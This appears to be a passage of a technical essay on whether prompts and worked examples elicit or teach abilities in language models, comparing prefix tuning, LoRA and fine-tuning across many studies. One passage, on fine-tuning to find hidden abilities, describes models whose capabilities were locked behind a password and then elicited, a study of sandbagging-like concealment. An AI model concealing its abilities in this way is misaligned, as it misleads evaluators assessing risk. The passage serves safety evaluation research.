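The internal evidence is more mixed. Skianis and Likas compared how the phrase and the update each shifted the network's activity at the end of the prompt, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.95 in one run, about 0.5 in two and 0.16 in the last. The update in the first run shifted activity in almost the same direction as the phrase and brought accuracy to 64 per cent. The update in the last run shifted it in a largely different direction but still raised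 accuracy from 41 to 57 per cent.

The editors worked in a similar way on simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital. In most runs, the editor measured how sixteen examples in the prompt shifted the model's activity, then wrote that shift into the weights. The neatest updates added a few units that detect the prompt's format and then apply the shift. In the runs that finished, models with these updates scored about as well as the model given the examples. However, adding one example to the prompt lowered every updated model's accuracy by 5 to 18 points, because the example disturbed the format the update was built to detect.

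### Prompts made of numbers

Some methods fall between prompting and fine-tuning. One uses a soft prompt, a short series of vectors that takes the place of word embeddings at the start of the input. Because a soft prompt is made of numbers instead of words, gradient training can adjust it directly while the weights θ stay fixed. The resulting vectors generally don't correspond to any words.

Prefix tuning adds extra key and value vectors directly to every attention layer. In each layer, the model compares a token's query vector with the keys of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's value to use. It caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. A text prompt or a soft prompt fills this cache by passing through the network, whereas prefix tuning sets cache entries directly, so it can also produce entries that no input could.

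*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) describes training a model once to compress any prompt into a few special tokens, which can then replace the prompt for later questions. This avoids a separate training run for each prompt.

In *ReasonCACHE*, Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) used prefix tuning to teach reasoning. They trained the prefix to make worked solutions more probable, as in supervised fine-tuning, but did not change the model's weights. They trained prefixes of up to 1,024 entries per layer for LLaMA-2 on school and competition mathematics, and for Qwen2.5-7B on longer chains of thought.

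On GSM8K, the best prefix scored 44.8 points higher than the best prompt with ordinary exemplars and used 90 per cent less computation to answer. It needed 59 per cent less training data and 46 per cent fewer stored parameters than LoRA to reach 50 per cent accuracy. The parameter count excludes an auxiliary network that sometimes helps with training and isn't needed afterwards.

On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the prefix reached 41.92 per cent accuracy and beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Its answers were 34 per cent shorter than the fully fine-tuned model's. With so few questions, the margin of error is about 7 points either way. On the AIME, the prefix left accuracy at the original model's level of about 13 per cent, and fine-tuning lowered it to about 10. Gupta and colleagues attribute the AIME results to their training data, which excluded solutions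 longer than 4,096 tokens.

ReasonCACHE describes this as learning to reason "without any weight update". That is true of the model's weights θ, but gradient descent fitted the prefix's numbers to thousands of solutions. The method is much closer to LoRA than to a handwritten prompt in how it learns. It resembles a prompt in how it enters the model, since it affects only the conversations that load it.

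### Is a context a temporary weight update?

Two theoretical results suggest that even an ordinary prompt acts like a change of weights. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved that attention can carry out a step of training. Suppose the prompt contains N examples (x_i, y_i) and the task is to predict y from x with a single weight W, which starts at zero. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

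W = (η / N) × Σ y_i x_i

so the prediction for a new input x is (η / N) × Σ y_i x_i x. An attention layer with the y_i as values, the x_i as keys and x as the query computes this same sum, if it multiplies each value by the product of key and query. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, training gives W = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 and predicts 6 for an input of 3. Attention gets 0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6 without changing any weight.

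The proof assumes linear attention, without the softmax function that real language models use. It also assumes that each token holds both an input and its answer, that the task is linear regression, and that the layer's weights have suitable values. It shows that in-context learning can be gradient descent, but it does not show that this is what happens when a large model reads eight word problems.

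Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without Training*, made weaker assumptions about the network. In a transformer block, the output of attention goes into a second network, whose first layer has a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the last token when the model reads only the question, and a + Δa the output when it also reads the examples. Now define

W′ = W + (W Δa) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

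Multiplying W′ by a gives W a + W Δa, which is W(a + Δa), so a block with weights W′ and no examples gives exactly the same output as a block with weights W and the examples. The added matrix has rank 1, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter.

The identity holds for one block and one token position, and the connections that skip past parts of a real block require an extra correction. More importantly, both a and Δa depend on the question, so each question needs a different W′, whereas a lasting update has to work for every question. Skianis and Likas tried a fixed edit modelled on this formula, and it averaged 13 per cent on their word tasks, compared with 89 per cent for sixteen examples in the prompt. They tuned the edit very little, so a better version may exist, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it does.

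### What a prefix can't change

Other theorems concern the limits of acting through context. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, considered what a prefix does to a single attention layer with fixed weights. If a token gives a share λ of its attention to the prefix, the layer's output becomes

(1 − λ) × (output without the prefix) + (contribution of the prefix)

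The prefix reduces attention to all the other tokens by the same proportion, so a token that attended twice as much to one word of the question as to another still does. A prefix with a single entry can only push the output in one fixed direction. Fine-tuning can change the keys and queries, and therefore how much a token attends to one word relative to another.

The result also applies to text prompts, because a text prompt is a prefix whose keys and values come from words. In one experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a small transformer to sort numbers in ascending order. It could then learn to sort in descending order through full fine-tuning, but not through a prefix. They concluded that prefixes can bring out skills a model already has but may fail on tasks that need new patterns of attention.

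The strict version of the limit assumes that the layer's other inputs stay the same. In a deep network, a prefix changes the output of the first layer, so it can alter attention in later layers indirectly. The limit therefore does not rule out results like ReasonCACHE.

Gupta and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to favour prefixes. It also covers a single attention layer, for one fixed context, and counts how many new directions each method can add to the layer's value vectors. For a prefix with m entries and a LoRA update of rank r to the value matrix, the maximum numbers are

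- prefix: min(m, ν)
- LoRA: min(t, r, ν)

where t is the number of independent directions in the context and ν is the number of directions its values don't already cover. If t and ν are large, a prefix of 64 entries can add 64 directions and a rank-8 adapter only 8. With an adapter of rank 128, LoRA comes out ahead.

The two theorems are compatible because one is about which directions a layer can add and the other is about how it divides attention among the input tokens. Neither shows that training will find the useful directions, and the comparison with LoRA doesn't cover full fine-tuning.

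### What is left of the distinction?

A prompt and a weight update can have exactly the same effect on a single answer, as Dherin and colleagues' identity shows for one block. But a text prompt or prefix works only while it is in the model's context, whereas an update stays in the weights.

Prompts and weight updates also differ in which inputs they affect. When Skianis and Likas reworded the question format on their word tasks, accuracy with one editor's updates fell to 13 per cent, while examples in the prompt still gave 89 per cent. When they specified four wordings in advance for an editor to target, its average accuracy across the four rose from 32 to 78 per cent. The updates had been narrow mainly because the editor had targeted a single format.

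Training can also produce abilities that a prompt doesn't. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, tested a model with 0.8 billion weights on two kinds of spatial puzzle. With a published weight-space patch, which mostly stopped it from repeating itself endlessly, the model scored 22.1 and 33.7 per cent. Describing the solution method in the prompt lowered both scores slightly, and adding worked examples lowered the first to about 8 per cent, largely because the model often stopped without giving a readable answer. With a rank-1 LoRA adapter trained on worked solutions, the model scored 100 and 98.8 per cent.

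The trained adapters also affected questions other than the puzzles. The patched model had scored 94 and 92 per cent on two sets of questions about comparing distances. With the trained adapters, accuracy fell to between 0 and 2 per cent because the model applied its puzzle-solving routine to these questions too.

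## When do worked examples in a prompt count as eliciting reasoning?

Worked examples count as eliciting reasoning when they lead a model to use an ability it already has, rather than giving it something to copy. A right answer is evidence of this only if the new problem differs from the examples in a way that would make copying them produce a wrong answer.

### Supplying, teaching and eliciting

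A prompt can lead a model to the right answer in three ways. It can supply the answer, or a template that needs only new numbers. It can teach a procedure the model did not learn in training. Or it can elicit an ability already in the weights.

| What the prompt does | Exemplar | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies | The cafeteria problem: 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 | The same cafeteria problem | 9 |
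| Teaches | "a ◇ b means double a, then subtract b. So 3 ◇ 1 = 6 − 1 = 5." | What is 7 ◇ 4? | 10 |
| Elicits | Roger's tennis balls: 2 × 3 = 6, then 5 + 6 = 11 | The cafeteria problem | 9 |

The last row is the example that Wei and colleagues used to introduce chain-of-thought prompting. Roger's solution multiplies and then adds, so copying it with the cafeteria's numbers would give 23 + 20 × 6 = 143. The worked example doesn't mention subtraction, so the model has to get that step from somewhere else.

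Changing the exemplar helps tell the cases apart. If the prompt supplies the answer, replacing 9 with 12 in the exemplar should make the model answer 12. If the prompt teaches the meaning of ◇, changing "double" to "triple" should change the answer from 10 to 17. If the prompt only elicits arithmetic, the model should still answer 9 after a different exemplar or a short instruction to think step by step.

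A prompt can do more than one of these things. For example, a model that learns ◇ from the prompt still has to be able to double and subtract.

### Why the test problem has to be new

The argument for testing on new problems has four steps:

1. A right answer supports the claim that a model reasoned only if reasoning was more likely than copying to produce it.
2. If copying from the exemplars would also give the right answer, both explanations predict it about equally well.
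3. Such an answer is therefore no evidence of reasoning.
4. So the test problem must be one on which copying fails.

Suppose a model that reasons solves 90 per cent of problems, whether or not they resemble the worked examples in the prompt. A model that only copies the examples might also solve 90 per cent of the problems that closely resemble them, so a right answer on those problems doesn't help distinguish reasoning from copying. On problems where copying works only 5 per cent of the time, a right answer is 18 times as likely from the model that reasons.

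A model may reason through a problem that it could have solved by copying from the worked examples, but its answer won't show that it reasoned. Researchers also need to know how the model performs without the examples, because the examples can't have elicited an ability that the model was already using.

Wei and colleagues conceded that two of their own tasks were "toy tasks" because the exemplars already provide "perfect solution structures", so the model only has to repeat the steps with new symbols. In one task, the model joins the last letters of the words in a name. In the exemplar for "Lady Gaga", the last letters are "y" and "a", which make "ya". For "Amy Brown", the model can reuse the exemplar's sentences to get "yn". In the other task, the model counts coin flips to determine which side is up.

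Small models still failed, so following the template took some ability. For example, the model has to find the last letter of "Amy", which the exemplar doesn't supply. But the largest PaLM model could already solve the coin problems with answer-only exemplars, so its success with worked exemplars doesn't show that the worked steps elicited anything. Wei and colleagues therefore tested models on longer names and more flips than the exemplars contained, which a fixed template can't handle.

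### Kinds of novelty

A problem can be new in several ways, and each way rules out a different explanation for a model's right answer. Suppose a prompt contains two solved problems. In one, Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each, so he has 11. In the other, 4 children share 12 sweets equally and get 3 each.

| What is new | Test problem | Explanation ruled out | Explanation that remains |
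|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Roger has 7 balls and buys 3 cans of 4. (19) | Repeating the answer 11 | Putting new numbers into Roger's solution |
| Wording | Three boxes of 4 books arrive at a shelf that holds 7. (19) | Filling in the numbers in the order they appear | Using the same two operations for every story |
| More steps | Roger has 7 balls and buys 3 cans of 4, then 2 cans of 5. (29) | Following a solution of fixed length | Repeating one familiar step |
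| Combination of steps | Roger has 7 balls, buys 3 cans of 3, and 4 people share all the balls equally. (4) | Copying either exemplar from start to finish | Recalling a similar combination from training |
| Rule | In a magic shop, each can doubles the balls you have. Roger has 5 and buys 2 cans. (20) | Using the ordinary method for cans | Applying the stated rule with familiar arithmetic |

The table lists the tests roughly from weakest to strongest, but the problems don't always get harder, since a confusing story can cause more errors than an extra step. A new rule tests something different from the other four. If the rule is absent from training, the model must have taken it from the prompt, and only the arithmetic used to apply it can have come from the weights, so success is evidence of teaching.

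A problem that is absent from the prompt may still be in the training data. Language models train on huge amounts of text, including school mathematics, and GSM8K has been public with its solutions since 2021. Training on similar problems doesn't rule out elicitation, because a prompt can only elicit an ability the model already has. But elicitation is in doubt if the training data included the same problem and the model can reproduce its answer from memory. Generating problems with new random numbers makes this much less likely, although the model may still have learned the template.

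### Exemplars with the wrong labels

Another way to find out what exemplars contribute is to put errors in them. If the model learns a procedure from the exemplars, a wrong procedure should lead to wrong answers. But the errors should matter little if the exemplars mainly identify a task the model already knows, as long as that task remains recognisable.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in exemplars, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 datasets, usually with 16 exemplars. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. The average loss was 2.6 points on text classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

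Other changes lowered scores more. Using unrelated sentences as the example texts lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most settings. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted a label directly from the text. When the exemplars no longer paired texts with labels, scores were close to or below those with no exemplars. The models therefore used the exemplars to identify the kind of text, the possible answers and the format, much more than to learn which answer went with which text.

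This is good evidence for the locating account. Min and colleagues conclude that models do not learn a new task from the exemplars if learning means picking up the link between texts and labels, but that they do if learning is defined more broadly to include adapting to a format. Like Reynolds and McDonell, Min and colleagues think exemplars locate a task, but they also consider exemplars the clearest way to locate it.

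Some results differ greatly from the averages. For example, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points on a set of financial texts. The experiments also cover only classification and multiple-choice tasks, where the exemplars contain no reasoning steps.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, added a condition that tests more directly whether exemplars teach the model. They replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, reassigned for each prompt, and removed all instructions, so the model could learn what each number meant only from the exemplars. They tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 classification datasets.

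Accuracy rose with model size and the number of exemplars when the labels were arbitrary but consistent, and stayed roughly flat when they were random. With 32 exemplars, the largest models scored well above their random-label results. Large models can therefore learn something from a prompt that small models cannot.

The models learned something quite limited, though, because a model that can already recognise a positive review only has to learn to call it "1". Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that matching patterns in the prompt to concepts from training might be an advanced form of recognising a known task.

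### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

Worked solutions offer a better test of reasoning, because a researcher can break the logic without changing the rest. *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) did this by hand for every exemplar in its prompts. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution is 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid one starts with the sister's 10 extra chocolates, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach 39.

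They tested an instruction-trained GPT-3 on 800 GSM8K problems, with these results:

| Exemplars | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid reasoning | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Reasoning in a scrambled order | 23.1 |
| Reasoning about a different problem | 11.0 |

Exemplars with invalid reasoning preserved 81 per cent of the score achieved with valid reasoning, or 73 per cent of the gain over exemplars with answers only. The experiment also meets the novelty condition in an unusual way, because copying the method in the exemplars would give nonsense. When the model's answer was right, its steps were almost always valid. The prompt seems to have led the model to write relevant steps, and the logic seems to have come from its training.

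Validity still made some difference. On 196 of the 800 problems, only one of the two prompts led to the right answer. This was the prompt with valid reasoning on 134 problems and the one with invalid reasoning on 62. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. The invalid exemplars also ended with correct answers, so that prompt was not entirely wrong.

The last row of the table shows that when the reasoning in the exemplars was about people and quantities that were not in their questions, the model's reasoning often had the same flaw. In 15 of 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues read, the reasoning was irrelevant to the question. A prompt can therefore elicit arithmetic while the model copies other features of the exemplars, including harmful ones.

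Wang and colleagues conclude that success with chain-of-thought prompts doesn't show that models learn to reason from a few examples. They recommend testing models on tasks they know less about beforehand. Their results for Flan-PaLM support this advice. Google had already trained it on chains of thought for both kinds of task in the study, and none of the damaged prompts affected it much.

Critics objected that such findings came from a few fairly easy tasks. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) therefore tested prompts on the 23 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, which were chosen because language models had done worse on them than people had. One of the invalid exemplars included the reasoning that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today is 11/12/2018. On average, prompts with valid reasoning scored highest, prompts with invalid reasoning scored slightly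 lower, and both beat prompts that gave only answers.

While preparing the prompts, Schaeffer and colleagues found errors in the published exemplars for at least three of the tasks. One gave −61 × −3 as 123, when it is 183. Researchers had been using these exemplars as valid, apparently without noticing the errors. The study used only one model, Codex, and results varied greatly between tasks, so the small average difference doesn't mean that logic never matters.

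Both experiments suggest that, for the tasks they used, worked examples help a model locate a procedure it already knows rather than teach it a new one. They don't show that models can't learn a procedure from a prompt, because a model that already knows a better procedure is unlikely to adopt a broken one. The later finding by Cheng and colleagues that worked examples don't improve the reasoning of strong models has the same limitation.

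### Exemplars that share a concept with the problem

In *Can In-context Learners Learn a Reasoning Concept from Demonstrations?*, Štefánik and Kadlčík (2022) point out that randomly chosen exemplars rarely show the reasoning a particular question needs. To test more useful exemplars, they compared three random exemplars for each question with three that relied on the same concept as the question. For example, a question about which appliance can cook food depends on the fact that a stove generates heat, so its matched exemplars also depended on one thing generating another.

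If models learn reasoning from exemplars, matched exemplars should help more than random ones. Each of the four kinds of concept helped at least one model, so the exemplars contained useful information. But most models did not benefit consistently, and larger models were no better at using the matched exemplars. The exception was the T0 family, whose two models benefited in seven of eight tests. Some larger Flan models also appeared to benefit, but mainly because they did badly with random exemplars.

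The result counts against teaching for most of these models, but less strongly than it seems, because a matched exemplar can fail to help either when the model can't learn the concept or when it already knows the concept. Štefánik and Kadlčík also suspect that an instruction-trained GPT-3 may have seen some of the test questions in training. Repeating the test with invented concepts would separate these explanations, because no model could already know the concepts.

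### Objections to the novelty condition

People also generalise narrowly. A pupil who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper may get ten-digit ones wrong, and we don't conclude that the pupil can't multiply. It would be unfair to demand more of a language model, but the novelty condition requires only a problem that can't be solved by copying. Teachers apply the same condition when they set exam questions that differ from the ones they solved in class. A model that passes such a test but fails on much longer problems has still shown the ability, though a more limited one.

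*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour more reliable when the model could already produce it within a realistic budget, such as a limited number of attempts. This definition covers following a format as well as solving equations. So exemplars that help only with two-word names may well elicit something, but it could be the ability to fill in a template. A claim that they elicit reasoning needs a test that separates the two abilities.

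A third objection is that correct answers to new problems don't prove that the process counts as reasoning. Wei and colleagues left that question open. They read the chains behind 50 of LaMDA's correct answers and found 48 sound, while two had reached the answer by coincidence. Reading the chains helps to rule out luck, but a sound chain may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

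The objection is correct, but it affects only what we call the process. Success on new problems can still support the claim that the worked examples brought out an ability to solve problems of a stated kind.

### Why a failure shows less than a success

If some suitable prompt gets a model to solve new problems reliably, the model has the ability to solve them. One clear success is therefore enough to show an ability, while showing its absence would mean ruling out every suitable prompt. If S(θ, z) is the score of a model with weights θ and prompt z, then

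ability(θ) ≥ S(θ, z)

for every prompt z that doesn't supply the answers. Wei and colleagues made the same point when they wrote that standard prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. For example, an evaluator who had given GPT-3 only the bare MultiArith questions would have missed most of what it could do with a step-by-step instruction.

The inequality holds for the model's true scores, but measured scores can violate it. Someone who tries a hundred prompts and reports the best result will partly be reporting luck. Choosing the prompt on one set of problems and testing it on another avoids this.

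Two models can also fail equally often for different reasons, and further training may then help one much more than the other. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared saved versions of the open model OLMo from different points in its training. Two versions each solved 3.5 per cent of a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, one solved at most 8.5 per cent and the other reached 55 per cent.

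### Fine-tuning to find hidden abilities

Nobody can try every prompt, so people who evaluate what a model can do also fine-tune it. This matters most when they want to rule out a dangerous ability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods: prompting a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning a model on the particular task.

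In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested elicitation methods on models with abilities they had hidden behind a password. Because they knew the abilities were there, they could attribute any failure to find them to the method. According to a forum summary of the paper, fine-tuning was the most effective method that didn't use the password, few-shot prompting and writing the start of the model's answer worked reasonably well, and steering the model's internal activity did not. Abilities that come from ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than these artificial ones.

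Fine-tuning also outperformed a long prompt in meemi and Järviniemi's *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*. They gave GPT-3.5 a list that maps each number to another, for example 25 to 20 and 20 to 15. The model had to say which number is two moves from 25, in this case 15, without writing any steps. With 50 examples in the prompt and a list of six numbers, it was right about 60 per cent of the time for two moves and did poorly for three. Fine-tuning on 900 examples worked considerably better.

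They wanted to elicit an ability rather than teach one, but conceded that the line between the two is unclear. Nine hundred examples might have taught the model a faster way to follow the list. Despite several attempts at fine-tuning, the model never learned to make two moves in each of two lists and add the results. A commenter suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service was at fault. Customers couldn't inspect how the service worked, so this failure doesn't show that the model lacked the ability.

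The format of the training examples can affect the outcome too. In another forum experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to play chess. It made fewer illegal moves when each game was written as one list of moves than when the same moves were split into alternating chat messages. An evaluator who had tried only the chat format would have underestimated the model.

### The same test for fine-tuning

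Fine-tuning needs the same novelty test as exemplars, because training examples can also supply answers or teach a procedure. In a later forum experiment, a researcher fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o mini to label 256 tweets as positive or negative, using a different pair of labels for each version. All the versions learned the task and could also do it in French. But when an instruction asked for the opposite of the usual answer, only versions trained with natural labels, such as "positive" and "negative", ever succeeded. Versions trained with "horizontal" and "vertical" did not, a difference that testing on more English tweets would not have revealed.

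Passing a novelty test still doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited the ability or taught it, and neither does a large gain. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the original model, Li and Liu give this formula for two possible outputs, a and b:

new odds of a over b = old odds × exp((R_a − R_b) / β)

R is the reward for each output and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a sound solution starts out a thousand times less likely than a faulty one, the sound solution earns a reward of 1 and the faulty one 0, and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the sound solution by about 22,000, making it 22 times as likely as the faulty one. Accuracy rises from 0.1 per cent to 96 per cent, although the model could already produce the sound solution before training.

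Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to separate eliciting from teaching by how much the model has to learn from the data. They add up the model's loss on each training example, measured just before the model trains on it, and subtract the total loss the final model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference, in bits, estimates how much useful information the training put into the weights.

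Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and its loss per question is 1 bit when it guesses and 0.1 bits once trained. If it improves after 5 examples, its total loss above the trained level is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. If it needs 500 examples, this excess is 450 bits. Both models start and finish with the same accuracy, but the one that needed only 5 examples probably had the ability already. If the labels are random, the loss on new examples never falls, so the excess is about zero.

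*Bits That Count* (2026) reports this difference in real models. Eliciting an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level, and sometimes a single example was enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half the gain from full fine-tuning. Changing so few weights leaves little room to learn a new skill. However, Donoway and colleagues warn that a model also learns the answer format early in training, which can look like a quick gain in ability.

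Mao and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning experiment that resembles the random-label experiments with exemplars. They assigned rewards at random, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. They trained two versions of OLMo on the same written answers with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of the model's main training, and the other from slightly later, after some more specialised training. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7.

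The prompt mattered even here. They replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an even later version, which started at 20.5 per cent. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5 per cent on real problems. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23 per cent. The instruction contained no answers, so it seems to have brought out mathematical behaviour that random rewards could sometimes strengthen.

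The best runs make the method look more powerful than it is. Picking the highest of 32 results requires checking them against the right answers, which uses some of the information that random rewards were supposed to exclude. The average gains are safer evidence, and Mao and colleagues themselves define what a model can reach as an average over the randomness of training.

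## What happens when the problems differ from the examples?

Worked examples in a prompt often help a model solve problems slightly longer than the examples, but the benefit usually fades as the problems get longer. Very detailed examples can extend the benefit to much longer problems, and recent reasoning models solve many unfamiliar problems without examples. Many tests vary the length of the problem because a researcher can lengthen it without changing the method for solving it, and copying a short solution then gives a wrong answer.

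Wei and colleagues ran tests of this kind in their original experiments on chain-of-thought prompting. Every exemplar for the last-letter task used a two-word name, such as "Lady Gaga", while the test names had two, three or four words. These are the scores for Google's PaLM models with worked exemplars, in per cent (the two-word scores are rounded down):

| Weights (billions) | Two words | Three words | Four words |
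|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 62 | 85 | 59.6 | 13.4 |
| 540 | 99 | 94.8 | 63.0 |

The models failed on the longer names when the exemplars gave only the answers. The largest model must have done more than fill in a template, because no exemplar contained a third letter to add. But its score fell from 94.8 to 63.0 per cent when the names had one more word. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps large enough models generalise to longer inputs. Their results support this for one or two extra steps, and they didn't test longer names.

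### Stacking blocks

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested much larger changes in length using Blocksworld, a standard test for planning software in which the solver moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Its main comparison used an easy version, where every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. To build a stack of A, B and C, from bottom to top, the solver picks up B, puts it on A, picks up C and puts it on B.

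They compared several prompts, from general to specific, on 261 of these problems. The stacks had 3 to 20 blocks, but the exemplars showed stacks of only two or three. A program checked each plan and accepted it only if every move was legal and the final stack was right. These are the scores in per cent, for models from 2023 and 2024:

| Prompt | What it demonstrates | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
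|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | Nothing | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | Nothing | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Planning proof | Checking that each move is legal, for any planning problem | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| General Blocksworld method | Putting every block on the table, then building the stacks | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Stacking method | Building one stack from blocks on the table | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

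GPT-4's accuracy rose from 3.8 to 59.3 per cent with the stacking prompt, the most specific of the five. Stechly and colleagues separately tested an even narrower prompt, for stacks in alphabetical order. The gain shrank as the stacks grew, and no prompt kept accuracy high much beyond a handful of blocks, whereas ordinary planning software solved every problem.

Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns in the exemplars rather than learning a general procedure. As evidence, they write that only the most specific prompt came near the 59.3 per cent, but their own table doesn't support this. The general Blocksworld method brought GPT-4 to 51.3 per cent, achieving 86 per cent of the stacking prompt's gain. The two prompts were only 3.5 points apart for GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude 3 Opus did better with the general one.

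The models also had to adapt the general method. Its exemplars began with stacked blocks, so the models had to infer that they could skip the first half, which takes stacks apart. A better explanation for the scores may be that both successful prompts show how to choose the next move, while the planning proof mainly shows how to check that a move is legal.

The decline on taller stacks is stronger evidence for their conclusion, but a model that had learned the method could also show this decline if it made occasional mistakes. The solver has to pick up and place every block except the bottom one, so a stack of three takes four moves and a stack of 20 takes 38. A model that gets each move right 95 per cent of the time will complete the stack of three 81 per cent of the time, but the stack of 20 only 14 per cent of the time.

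Self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, did not solve the problem. With five sampled plans per problem, GPT-4 Turbo's score with the stacking prompt fell from 40.6 to 24.5 per cent, while Claude 3 Opus's rose slightly, from 24.5 to 26.4 per cent. Voting works when correct attempts produce the same answer, but in most cases all five plans were different.

### Longer versions of familiar tasks

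To find out whether Blocksworld was unusual, Stechly and colleagues made longer versions of tasks from earlier research on chain-of-thought prompting. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on up to 28 coin flips, lists of up to 20 words, and arithmetic expressions with up to 29 operations. They also invented a variant of the letter task, in which a word's position in the list determines which of its letters to take. For "Craig Alice", the answer is "Cl". The scores are averages over all lengths, in per cent:

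| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters | Letters by position | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56.4 | 10.0 | 1.8 | 24.1 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7 | 52.5 | – | 56.1 |
| Worked exemplars | 98.9 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 50.4 |
| Exemplars with wrong reasoning | 96.8 | 48.2 | – | – |

Coin flips were the only task where the method clearly extended to long problems. With the exemplars from Wei and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo made no errors on problems with one to four flips, and in a further test its accuracy first fell below 90 per cent at 31 flips. The task is easy, though, because the model only has to count the flips and check whether the total is odd or even.

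On the last-letters task, worked exemplars helped greatly with short lists, but on long ones accuracy fell back to the level of a plain question, a drop that the average doesn't show. Even on long lists, the exemplars brought the model's answers closer to the correct string. The answers tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that the exemplars changed the style of the output without teaching the procedure. But a model that follows the procedure and sometimes drops or repeats a letter would produce similar errors.

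Exemplars with wrong reasoning did nearly as well as correct ones on both tasks where Stechly and colleagues tried them. The short instruction did slightly better than worked exemplars on the last-letter and arithmetic tasks. These results agree with the experiments on invalid reasoning described earlier, in which exemplars mostly prompted the model to write steps and the model supplied the method itself.

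Two other results suggest exemplars can contribute more than that. They raised accuracy from 1.8 to 26.0 per cent on letters by position, a rule the model had probably never practised. When the arithmetic prompt also stated that every intermediate result was a single digit, accuracy was 69.3 per cent with worked exemplars and 42.8 per cent with the step-by-step instruction.

### Do small errors add up?

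Stechly and colleagues used the arithmetic task to test whether small mistakes cause the failures on long problems. Every number in an expression and every intermediate result is a digit from 1 to 9. For example, 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)) becomes 3 / (9 − 6), then 3 / 3, then 1. Only 118 one-step calculations can occur: 36 additions, 36 subtractions, 23 multiplications and 23 divisions.

Stechly and colleagues gave all 118 sums to GPT-4 Turbo and four other models, and every model got them all right. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long expressions, so they argue that accumulating error can't explain the failures and that the model had not learned the procedure from the examples.

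Their test rules out errors from not knowing the sums. But each step also requires the model to find the innermost bracket, put the result in the right place and copy the rest of the expression. If it does all this correctly in 98 per cent of steps, it will get through 29 steps without a mistake only 56 per cent of the time, even with perfect arithmetic. To separate a faulty procedure from occasional slips, researchers would have to find the first wrong step in each chain and see what kind of mistake it was.

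### Prompts that extend to longer problems

The best evidence that a model can learn a procedure from a prompt and apply it to much longer problems comes from *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022), which predates Stechly and colleagues' study. The researchers gave OpenAI's Codex three solved additions whose answers had at most five digits, then tested it on additions with answers of up to 19 digits. At 19 digits it scored 90.5 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent when the examples gave only the answers.

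Algorithmic prompting spells out every operation and the reason for it, because an ordinary worked example can fit more than one rule. In 182 + 376, for instance, only the tens column produces a carry. The correct rule is to carry when a column adds up to more than 9, but the example also fits other rules, such as carrying whenever one digit is odd and the other even. The detailed prompt states the calculation behind each carry, so the model doesn't have to infer the rule.

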